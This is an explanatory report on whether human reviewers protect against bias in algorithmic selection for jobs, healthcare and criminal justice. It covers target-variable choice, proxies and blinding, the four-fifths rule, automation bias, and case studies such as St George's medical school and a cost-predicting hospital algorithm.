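# Human-AI integration in high-stakes selection decisions: does a human in the loop protect against bias and manipulation?

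## Where people and machines each act in a selection decision

A selection decision is a choice of which people from a pool receive something scarce or consequential, such as a job, release from custody, a welfare benefit or a medical treatment. Employers, courts, agencies and hospitals increasingly make these choices with a decision system, which is software that scores, ranks or recommends candidates. Often they also keep a human in the loop, a reviewer who can accept or change each recommendation before it takes effect. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person does not by itself improve the outcome, although many people see human review as a necessary safeguard against biased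 or faulty software.

### From application form to decision

Suppose an employer has 300 posts to fill and receives 1,000 applications. A decision system scores the applications, and HR staff review the scores. Much of what happens to each applicant depends on choices people made before that person applied.

People have to decide what the software should predict. The employer wants good workers, but no database records that directly, so the people building the model pick a target variable, a recorded outcome that stands in for what the employer wants, such as supervisors' ratings of past hires or whether they stayed a year. That outcome can be a poor substitute. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes the system at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters look for candidates to fill other companies' vacancies. Jobindex does not know whether those companies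 hire the people its recruiters contact, so it trained its recommender on whether candidates responded positively or negatively to the job on offer. Of about 1.35 million contacts between April 2023 and July 2025, 15% drew a positive response, 14% a negative one and 71% none. A model trained on these responses predicts which candidates will welcome a message about a job, and they may not be the ones who would do the job best.

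The employer also chooses the inputs. Qualifications and experience are obvious choices, but the employer can also ask for a postcode, a photograph or a recorded video interview, which may reveal more than it asked for. The law restricts or forbids unequal treatment based on protected attributes, which include race, sex and age. Permitted information that reveals a protected attribute is called a proxy. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, lists voice timbre as a possible proxy for gender, and the names and languages on a CV as proxies for a migrant background.

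Blinding means withholding information from a person or a model so that it cannot affect the decision. Jobindex masks photographs, names, dates of birth and gender in the search results that its recruiters see, but shows education, work history and, if the candidate gave it, location. Blinding the software and blinding the reviewer are separate decisions with separate effects, and an employer could do either without the other.

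A reviewer sees the application only at this stage. At Jobindex, recruiters first see a list of recommended candidates, which they may use or skip, and then search a database of over 180,000 CVs with keywords and filters. For each vacancy, they view about 106 CVs on average and contact 23. Even without a recommender, software affects what the reviewer sees. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023) draws on work with HR officers at a large European company, who used a commercial hiring platform to narrow each pool of applicants to a smaller set of suitable ones. The officers could view candidates only in the orders that the platform's sorting fields, such as last name, allowed. If an officer sorts by last name and stops reading once the shortlist is full, alphabetical order partly determines who is on it.

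After the 300 offers have gone out, someone can audit the results by counting who got in from each group and later comparing how the new staff perform. The audit can't show how the 700 rejected applicants would have done. Its data are also used in the next round of hiring. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) ends the hiring pipeline at selection, after sourcing, screening and interviewing. Fabris and colleagues add the evaluation of employees after they start work, because records of how long people stayed are used as training targets for the models that screen later applicants. If supervisors underrate women this year, the models can give lower scores to women who apply next year.

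### Approving, stepping in, and setting rules

Our employer could ask reviewers to approve every case, which would take 50 hours for 1,000 applications at three minutes each. It could let the system's output stand unless a supervisor steps in to handle an exception. Or people could set rules in advance, such as a minimum score, and let the software apply them without anyone looking at individual files. Kaya and Bogers use roughly matching terms from Methnani and colleagues. A human in the loop influences every decision cycle, a human on the loop monitors and intervenes only as needed, and a human out of the loop has no part in running the system. The last arrangement suits collision detection, where a person would react too slowly.

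The EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind because a person can still stop an output before it harms anyone. Oversight during design arguably matters more, because a badly chosen target variable shifts all 1,000 scores, and a reviewer who corrects one file at a time may never see the pattern.

Having people step in on exceptions also has a weakness, because someone must define what counts as an exception. EDPS notes that a system may register high uncertainty about a case and still proceed if its builders gave it no way to hand the case to a person. In a welfare system, the trigger for a handover might be a mismatch between an applicant's declared income and the income on record.

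A right to approve every case also doesn't guarantee that anyone exercises judgment. In 2017 the Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool, and EDPS presents this as a classic case of undue deference. Frequent agreement is weak evidence of deference, though, because officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. The same document describes a clearer failure of oversight. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust grades based on schools' past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

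### Rules, trained models and language models

The simplest decision system is a fixed rule, such as rejecting any applicant for a driving job who has no licence. A person writes the rule, and a reviewer can read it and see exactly why it excluded someone.

A trained model replaces the written rule with weights that a statistical procedure fits to past cases. People choose the target and the inputs, and the procedure sets the weight of each input. The Jobindex recommender, for example, computes a matching score from the text of a job posting and the text of a CV, then shows the recruiter the CVs with the highest scores. Nobody wrote down what makes a good match, so a recruiter who doubts a score has no written rule to check it against.

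A language model, the technology behind chatbots, has already been trained on a large body of general text when an employer starts using it. The employer writes an instruction in ordinary prose and supplies whole CVs. Fabris and colleagues expected such models to spread from screening chats into sourcing and evaluation. These models make two of the choices described above less clear, because the employer may never have picked a target variable and the model can use every proxy in the CV unless someone removes it. A language model can also produce fluent reasons for its ranking, which a reviewer may find convincing even if they do not reflect how the model produced the ranking.

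### What "bias" means

People who argue about whether a decision system is biased are often arguing about different things.

One meaning of bias is unequal treatment of similar candidates, as when a white applicant gets an interview and a black applicant with the same record does not. Researchers test for this by sending employers applications that differ only in the protected attribute. Fabris and colleagues report that black applicants hear back less often than otherwise identical white applicants.

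Bias can also mean unequal selection rates, where an employer hires a smaller share of one group than of another, whatever the cause. And it can mean systematic error in predicting merit, as when a model's scores understate how well women would do the job. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) calls the absence of the first problem outcome fairness and the absence of the second accuracy fairness. It also observes that most research on hiring algorithms compares groups and pays less attention to fairness between individuals.

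A system can meet one definition of fairness and fail another. If the men in an applicant pool have more relevant experience than the women, software that treats similar candidates alike and predicts performance correctly will still select men at a higher rate. An employer could equalise the rates with a quota, but would then sometimes treat similar candidates differently. According to *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, the American Psychological Association, in its principles for personnel selection, urges practitioners to find and reduce predictive bias but rejects the idea that fairness requires equal outcomes.

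Kaya and Bogers take an intermediate approach and ask whether selection rates are equal among qualified candidates. If Q is the set of qualified candidates, the condition is P(selected | woman, in Q) = P(selected | man, in Q). This deals with the objection about experience, but it requires someone to define "qualified". If past discrimination kept women out of the jobs that count as experience, fewer women will count as qualified, and the measure will not detect that unfairness.

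### The selection-rate ratio

The standard measure of unequal selection rates is one group's rate divided by another's. Say the 1,000 applicants are 600 men and 400 women, and the employer hires 210 men and 90 women. The men's rate is 210/600, or 35%, and the women's is 90/400, or 22.5%. The selection-rate ratio is 0.225/0.35, or about 0.64.

In US practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. The threshold comes from 1978 guidelines, under which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally regards a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The employer must then justify the procedure, typically by showing that it predicts job performance. The employer in our example would meet the threshold by hiring 105 women and 195 men, although equal rates would require 120 women. EEOC adds that a smaller gap may still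 count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. When there are few applicants, a single hire can push the ratio below 0.8. An employer that hires three of ten men and two of ten women has a ratio of 0.67, but hiring one more woman and one fewer man would put the men behind.

The result also depends on which part of the process an auditor measures. For example, software might shortlist 330 of 600 men and 170 of 400 women, a selection-rate ratio of 0.77, and reviewers might then hire 180 of those men and 120 of those women. Overall, 30% of each group would be hired, for a ratio of 1. Under the guidelines, federal agencies usually examine the separate steps only if the total process shows adverse impact, so in most cases they would take no action against this employer. Yet the software favored men, and the final rates are equal only because the reviewers hired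 a larger share of the shortlisted women than of the shortlisted men. An audit of a human in the loop therefore needs the numbers from both steps.

National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency planned to rescind the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review, but no final rule seems to have followed by early December. If the guidelines were rescinded, workers could still challenge a practice for its unequal effects under the statute, and the ratio would remain a convenient rule of thumb. Kaya and Bogers use it that way in Denmark, where the American threshold has no legal force.

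### How reviewers and machines can go wrong together

Automation bias is following a machine's advice despite available evidence that the advice is wrong. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even though they could see the images.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's advice even though following it would give better results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists both errors among the ways joint work fails, since people may accept a wrong recommendation because the system seems authoritative or reject a right one because they do not understand it. A preference for human advice does not by itself show aversion. Kaya and Bogers mention an experiment by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted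 recommendations from human experts more than those from AI, which would be sensible if the experts were better. For the same reason, an override rate is hard to interpret alone. A reviewer who overrides 5% of recommendations could be too deferential or too stubborn, depending on how many were wrong.

Augmentation means that people using a machine do better than people alone. Synergy means that the two together do better than either alone. If reviewers judge 70 of 100 applicants correctly, the software 80, and reviewers using the software 76, there is augmentation without synergy. An employer that never tested the software by itself would see the improvement from 70 to 76 but would not know that the software alone would have judged 80 correctly.

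Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combinations fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Their 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found the same pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. These averages measure performance across many kinds of task, so they don't show how reviewers affect bias.

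### Three claims to test

The case for keeping people in selection decisions rests on three claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

One claim is that people must choose the variables and decide what to blind, because someone has to judge whether a supervisor's rating is a fair stand-in for good work and which information should stay out of the decision. This claim concerns the design of the process, and could be true even if having people review individual files achieved nothing.

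Another claim is that people guard against systems built to mislead them. Manipulation here means arranging or altering information so that a decision-maker reaches the conclusion someone else wants. To catch it, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the system, but in our employer's case the score, the ranking and perhaps the written reasons all come from the system itself.

The remaining claim is synergy, meaning that people and machines together perform better than either alone. The pooled experiments are evidence against synergy as a general rule, but their results vary widely around the average, so it may still hold for particular tasks and ways of dividing the work.

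## Choosing the variables and the outcome to predict

Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2024), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, argue that people have to choose the variables themselves, even though an employer could let software search thousands of pieces of information for whatever best predicts an outcome. They build partly on *Institutions Promoting or Countering Deliberate Ignorance*, a 2021 book chapter by Teichman, Talley and colleagues about how organisations can arrange not to know things.

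### Why data cannot settle the choice

A model trained on past decisions can inherit their biases. Teichman and colleagues give the example of a bank that derives a lending rule from its employees' past credit assessments.

The next premise is that the records don't show which differences between people ought to count. US courts, for example, generally exclude a defendant's criminal record when deciding guilt but rely on it heavily when deciding the sentence, as Hertwig and colleagues note. A criminal record might well help to predict guilt, but lawmakers decided that it should count only in sentencing, and no amount of court data would have produced that rule.

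Even an instruction to be as accurate as possible leaves open the moral question of how errors should be divided between groups. Teichman and colleagues imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to one race and 10% to another. One model is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority, so it is 90% accurate overall. Another is right about 85% of each group. Ordinary training would select the first model because its overall accuracy is higher. A designer could reasonably prefer the second, but would have to build that preference into the training.

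People must therefore decide what a system may use, what it should predict and whose errors matter. This conclusion is fairly modest, because somebody makes these decisions anyway, if only by accepting a default, and the argument does not show that people will make them well.

Hertwig and colleagues take their test of a good choice from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own race, sex, wealth or abilities. An employer who wants to give points for unpaid internships could ask whether she would accept that rule if she didn't know whether her parents could have supported her through one. Hertwig and colleagues mostly apply the veil to the software instead, which never receives the protected attributes. But a blinded model doesn't choose principles. Someone who can see race and sex in the data still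 has to decide what to hide, and then check that the remaining inputs don't act as proxies for it.

They advise preferring simple models whose inputs people pick deliberately at the outset. An auditor can read such a model whether it is made by hand or with software. The START decision tree, which first responders use to sort casualties after a disaster, is entirely hand-made. Software can also generate many small decision trees that predict about equally well, and experts can then pick the one they find most acceptable.

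### Experts choose and a formula adds

Psychologists arrived at a similar division of labour to improve accuracy. In a 1972 study, Hillel Einhorn had doctors rate particular features of biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease and judge overall severity. The overall judgments did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the doctors' feature ratings did. Einhorn called this "expert measurement and mechanical combination".

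In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes asked how much the weights in a linear model matter. Such a model multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results. In a "proper" model, a statistical procedure finds the weights that best predict the outcome. In an "improper" model, the weights are set some other way, and the simplest option is to make them all equal. Dawes presented evidence that even improper models predict numerical outcomes, such as students' grades, better than experts' intuition does.

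*Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes psychologist Daniel Kahneman's recipe for such a model: pick some variables that have been valid predictors, put them on a common scale, and add them. The usual scale is the standard score, which is the candidate's value minus the pool's average, divided by the pool's standard deviation. Here are two invented candidates, with standard scores in brackets.

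| | Pool average | Standard deviation | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-sample test | 60 | 10 | 70 (+1.0) | 60 (0.0) |
| Interview rating | 6 | 2 | 6 (0.0) | 7 (+0.5) |
| Years of experience | 4 | 2 | 3 (−0.5) | 7 (+1.5) |
| Total | | | +0.5 | +2.0 |

Candidate B wins, and would still win if the employer doubled the weight of any one variable. But if the employer leaves out experience, A wins by 1.0 to 0.5. Suppose A has less experience because she spent four years caring for a child. The employer has to decide whether those years should count against her, because the formula can't determine that.

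Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, suggests that such crude models work because the choice of variables already reflects some expertise. One of Dawes's models predicted the happiness of a marriage from how often a couple made love and how often they fought. Harford points out that Dawes could have chosen an irrelevant variable, such as monthly rainfall in Nigeria. Collins, in *Model complexity*, gives a statistical reason, the trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights can't pick up the chance patterns that partly determine weights fitted to a small sample.

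This second reason weakens as the sample grows. With millions of records, a procedure can estimate weights precisely and find useful predictors that no expert proposed, so the accuracy argument for having humans choose the variables is probably weaker now than it was in 1979. The moral argument is unaffected, because a variable can predict well and still be wrong for an employer to use.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

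A badly chosen target variable can do as much harm as a badly chosen input. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product using the records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For other patients above the 55th, the software alerted the patient's doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

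The software did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict what each patient would cost the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for black and white patients. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so an auditor who compared predictions with costs would have found little wrong.

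But black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for white patients. Their laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings were also worse. The disparity arose because the model predicted medical costs. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year, plausibly because they had poorer access to care and less reason to trust it. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore understate how ill black patients are.

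Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold for qualifying automatically with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same kind of inputs, again without race, and changed only the target. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The percentages are for patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

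| Target variable | Black patients in the group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models identify expensive and sick patients reasonably well, and a hospital could defend using any of them. But the black share of the group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

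The doctors who reviewed the scores could have corrected the problem, but they barely did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random, and 29.2% if those with the worst predicted health had been enrolled. The comparison is rough because enrolment also depended on administrative factors that the data did not capture. Even so, predicting health would have raised the share of black patients far more than the doctors' review did.

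The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By its measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They did not need to add race to the inputs or invent a new statistical technique.

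This strongly supports the view that people should think hard about which outcome to predict. But people had also chosen cost in the first place, and for reasonable reasons. The programmes exist partly to save money, insurers record costs carefully, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to judge ten of the most popular products in the field.

### St George's, where people chose everything

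In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, got tired of reading application forms. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his fellow assessors screened applicants and wrote a program to do the same, hoping it would save time and treat everyone consistently. In 1979 the program and the assessors both graded that year's applicants and agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening. This stage mattered a great deal because about three-quarters of applicants never reached an interview, and about 70% of those who did received an offer.

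The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three on average. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) reported in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or race. They stressed that the program added no new bias. It was built to reproduce the panel's own grading, so the high agreement that persuaded the school to trust it also measured how closely it had copied the panel's prejudice.

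The case is consistent with the claim that people must choose the variables, but it shows that this guarantees little protection against bias. It also weakens the argument for relying on simple, readable models, because staff at St George's did read the rules. An internal review found that the program took account of names and birthplaces, and Franglen replied that these rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. He was treating past practice as a justification for the rules.

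A readable model protects applicants only if someone who reads it is willing to report bias even if it angers colleagues. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, A. Burke and J. Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality. The Commission found that many of the staff involved did not know what the program contained, and that those who knew had failed to report the bias. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls that most of his colleagues ostracised him and that he heard he had lost any chance of a professorship.

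The written rules did eventually help expose the discrimination. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time and that St George's got caught because it had put its bias into a program, where investigators could find the points deducted. Other schools may have discriminated more. Lowry and Macpherson note that 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at the Westminster Medical School. The Commission published its findings on 25 February 1988, and Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records that the school accepted them. One recommendation was that application forms should ask about racial origin, because otherwise nobody could compare a school's admitted students with its applicants.

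### A bias that nobody had listed

The deductions at St George's were of a familiar kind, but software can also pick up on things that people would never think to put on a list of forbidden variables. Hertwig and colleagues describe models that learned to predict pneumonia from chest X-rays partly by detecting a metal token, which technicians at different hospitals placed on patients differently.

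Applicants now write résumés with language models, and employers use language models to read them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether a model favours its own writing. The study used 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations, all written by people before such tools became common. For each résumé, a model received the text without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of limited length. The same model then saw both summaries in random order and picked the stronger one. Both summaries described the same person, so only the writing differed.

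The measure of bias is the gap between how often the model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one. After statistical controls for length, tone, style and similarity of content, the gap for the five larger models ranged from 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means the model chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Statistical controls can miss real differences in quality, so the researchers also asked human annotators to compare some pairs. The three models in that comparison still chose their own summaries in cases where the annotators preferred the human ones.

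Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting. Each pool held two versions of five candidates, one with a human-written summary and one with the model's, and the model picked four of the ten. Versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. The effect would probably be smaller in a real pool, because real applicants differ in substance as well as style. The models also date from the time of GPT-4o, and employers have since moved to newer ones.

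Much of the bias against human writing could be a preference for machine-written prose in general, so "self-preference" may not be quite the right name. When the models compared their own summaries with those of other models, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Either way, the bias puts applicants who write their own summaries at a disadvantage.

Once the researchers knew about the bias, they could reduce it. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the gap from 82 points to 61. Letting two small models with weak preferences vote alongside GPT-4o cut the gap to 30.

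An employer could also list what the system may use instead of what it may not. Software that receives only a test score, a licence and years of experience can't favour a prose style, even if nobody anticipated that risk. Hertwig and colleagues similarly say that choosing attributes at the outset leaves less room for surprises. But this approach discards everything else in the résumé. And if a language model reads the résumés to fill in those few fields, its biases may still affect the selection.

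A more hopeful reply is that models can expose biases people would otherwise miss. Researchers can show a model thousands of pairs that differ in one respect and count its choices, which would be hard to do with a busy recruiter. Teichman and colleagues argue more generally that machine decisions are in principle easier to examine afterwards than human ones.

Software can even help choose the target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a tool called AEquity, which its developers tried on the health-cost problem. With a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, it could identify which outcome had the least racial distortion. However, people had chosen the three outcomes it compared (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions), and it needed to know each patient's race. So the reply is right about detection,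 but somebody still has to suspect a problem and collect the data that would reveal it.

### Which people should choose

Saying that people must choose the variables doesn't specify which people. In the hospital case, the manufacturer chose the outcome to predict, the hospital bought the product, and the doctors saw only the results. The manufacturer knew the data best but, even acting in good faith, followed its industry's usual practice. An employer knows more about the job than a vendor does but may have no say in what a finished product predicts. A regulator can forbid a variable everywhere but can't know which variables matter for each of thousands of jobs.

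After the St George's case, the Commission recommended that no one person should have sole responsibility for any stage of selection, and that everyone involved should find out what the program contains. These recommendations would have made Franglen's position harder to defend, but they don't cover who should prevail when those people disagree. Teichman and colleagues leave open what role public debate, legislatures, courts and agencies should each have, and whether regulators should intervene when engineers build a tool or only when someone uses it.

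Hertwig and colleagues would like to use surveys to give the public a say in what a system should ignore. Their main evidence comes from a 2023 study by Kozyreva and others on social media posts that spread harmful misinformation. Respondents decided whether to remove a post or suspend the account behind it. They were fairly consistent in responding to the topic, the severity of the harm and whether the account had posted such misinformation before. The account's political leaning and number of followers made almost no difference. Despite this agreement on which variables mattered, Republicans were less willing than Democrats to remove posts or penalise accounts.

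An earlier survey by Kozyreva and others (2021) found clear public opposition to using personal data to tailor political messages or online news. Neither study asked about jobs, bail or medical care, and Hertwig and colleagues list it as an open question whether people's views on what to hide converge at all. Those views may also depend on details that seem irrelevant. Teichman and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Ritov and Zamir of ways to change the make-up of a group of students or employees. People found a procedure much less acceptable if someone could in theory identify the candidates it had first selected and then dropped.

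Another weakness of surveys as a safeguard for minorities is that the majority determines the result. By Collier's account, most of his colleagues were angrier about the complaint than about the program, so a poll of staff at St George's might well have kept it running.

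## Hiding attributes from the algorithm

An employer who fears that software will discriminate by race or sex can withhold that information from it. This form of blinding is easy, and an outsider can check it by reading the list of inputs. It also works in some settings. Hertwig and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Minot and others reduced gender bias in medical models, without making them less accurate, by removing gendered language from clinical notes. But the remaining inputs may include proxies for the withheld attributes.

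### Delete, search, retrain, compare

To blind a model carefully, an employer deletes the protected attribute, checks the remaining inputs for proxies, retrains the model without the proxies it decides to drop, and compares the results across groups.

Proxies are hard to find partly because people disagree about what counts as one. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* requires a proxy to correlate closely with the protected attribute and to causally influence the model's output. Shoe size, for example, predicts sex fairly well but does no harm in a model that gives it no weight. Even so, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that nearly every commonly used input correlates at least slightly with group membership, and that some strongly correlated inputs, such as education in hiring, may be legitimate.

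The employer therefore needs a threshold. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on lending connected with the lender Upstart, notes that practitioners often grade proxies as low, medium or high, but nobody has a clear way to set thresholds that suit every group. Dropping a doubtful input may make the model worse, while keeping it carries some legal risk.

Removing an input and retraining the model can also increase disparity between groups. In a small simulation in *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), two of the three inputs jointly revealed a person's group. Deleting one of the two and retraining raised the measured disparity from 14.0% to 24.8%, and the other still carried information about the group.

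This is why the comparison at the end matters, and, as the St George's case showed, it requires a record of each applicant's group.

### How much of the gap survives

Suppose groups A and B have 500 equally suitable applicants each. Because of prejudice, recruiters used to hire 40% of A and 20% of B. The north of the city is home to 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The employer deletes group membership from its records and trains a model on the past decisions, with the applicant's area as the only input.

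| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from A | 400 | 100 |
| Applicants from B | 100 | 400 |
| Past hires from A (40%) | 160 | 40 |
| Past hires from B (20%) | 20 | 80 |
| Overall rate, which becomes the score | 36% | 24% |

The average score is 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 24 = 33.6% in group A and 0.2 × 36 + 0.8 × 24 = 26.4% in group B. Blinding has cut the gap from 20 points to 7.2.

But the employer has 300 posts to fill and gives them to the applicants with the highest scores. The 500 northerners are tied for the highest score, so the employer picks 300 of them at random. That means 240 people from A and 60 from B, or selection rates of 48% and 12%. The ratio between those rates is 0.25, compared with 0.5 under the old recruiters. The model's scores are less biased than the recruiters were, but selecting by rank gave every post to northerners, even though their scores were only modestly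 higher than southerners' scores. If the employer had run a lottery in which each applicant's chance equalled their score, the rates would have been 33.6% and 26.4%, for a ratio of 0.79.

There is a general rule for the average gap. If past decisions depended on group alone, the share of the gap that survives blinding equals the share of the variation in group membership that the remaining data explain. To see why, let G be 1 for people in A and 0 for people in B, and let p be the proportion of A among people with the same remaining data. The blind model's score is then 20% plus 20 points times p. The surviving share of the gap is the average of p in group A minus its average in group B, which works out as

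Var(p) / Var(G)

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. In the example p is 0.8 in the north and 0.2 in the south, so Var(p) is 0.09. Var(G) is 0.25, and 0.09/0.25 is 0.36. Of the original 20 points, 36% is 7.2.

The rule assumes that the model has enough data to learn the past rates accurately. Under the same rule, weak proxies add up. Suppose the model has two more clues that each match a person's group 80% of the time, and all three clues are independent within each group. Together they explain about 66% of the variation in group membership, and 13.2 of the 20 points remain. A CV can easily contain dozens of such clues.

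### When blinding harms the group it should protect

Groups A and B were equally suitable, so including group membership could add only prejudice to the model. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a case where the attribute, sex, is informative. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts, scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, and the version they examined did not use sex. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Across the scale, women reoffended about as often as men who scored roughly two points lower.

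Corbett-Davies and Goel apply this to a judge deciding whom to detain before trial. If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, the judge should detain people whose risk is at least 50%. By that standard, the judge should detain men who score 7 but release women with the same score. A judge who sees only the sex-blind score has to treat them alike, and any cut-off will detain some women while releasing men who are more dangerous. If the model included sex, a court could detain fewer people, particularly women, without reducing public safety.

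Some judges apparently make this correction themselves by mentally discounting women's scores, though the evidence is anecdotal. Wisconsin instead adopted separate tools for men and women, so that defendants don't depend on getting a judge who knows about the problem. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that the use of sex denied him due process. The state's Supreme Court accepted its use because it made the estimates more accurate, but did not rule on whether it violated equal protection.

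Blinding a model to an attribute harms a group when its members do better than other people with the same remaining data, and helps a group when its members do worse. For example, putting sex into a model that predicts reoffending raises the risk scores of men, including those who would never have reoffended, because men reoffend more often than women with the same remaining data.

All of this depends on what the records measure. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that police often arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences. A model given a defendant's race may therefore predict arrests more accurately, but partly because race helps it predict how the police behave. Likewise, giving the hiring model data on who belongs to group B would make it better at predicting the old recruiters' decisions and would bring back the full 20-point gap. Better accuracy is a reason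 to use a protected attribute only if the target variable is sound, and it is easy to choose the wrong target, as happened with the hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness.

### Inputs or outcomes

US fair-lending law developed around scrutiny of inputs, meaning what a lender may consider. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) draws on the problems above to argue that this approach no longer works once a lender prices loans using machine learning on large amounts of data.

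If a regulator forbids lenders to use protected attributes, other inputs can replace them, and the disparities may even grow. The regulator could also forbid proxies, but it would have to define and find them. Or it could restrict lenders to a short list of approved inputs. Gillis objects that this would make predictions much less accurate and entrench existing disadvantage. A person with no conventional credit history may be a good risk, and a lender can discover that only from unconventional data.

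The approved inputs may also be unfair. Gillis distinguishes inputs that accurately record unfair circumstances, such as the income of a woman whose employer underpays her, from inputs that measure people inaccurately. Hiding sex from the model does not correct either problem.

Gillis illustrates the argument with a simulated lender that learns from real mortgage applications in the Boston area. The data did not include defaults, so Gillis generated them from a model of lenders' rejections, scaled to match published default rates. The simulation can show that hiding inputs may fail, but it does not reliably indicate how large the disparities would be at a real bank.

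*Discriminating Credit Algorithms* (Gillis, 2020) proposes that, as an alternative to scrutinizing inputs, regulators run a lender's algorithm and examine the prices it produces. They would then test whether the disparities come from differences between borrowers that they consider legitimate. Regulators must therefore decide which differences are legitimate, so part of the argument about inputs remains. But they can argue about measured disparities instead of guessing what a list of inputs will produce.

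The legal case for blinding is still strong. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means using a protected attribute to decide, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice has unequal and unjustified effects. The classic example of the latter is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma for promotion, because the rule shut out many black employees and had little to do with the work. Blinding can't protect an employer from a disparate impact claim, but it removes the most obvious evidence of disparate treatment. An employer that feeds race into its model creates such evidence, even if it means to help. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability Under the Civil Rights Acts* disagrees with Gillis on these grounds. It argues that policies aimed at outcomes may permit illegitimate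 discrimination or require corrections that courts would probably strike down, and proposes a statistical test for each input instead.

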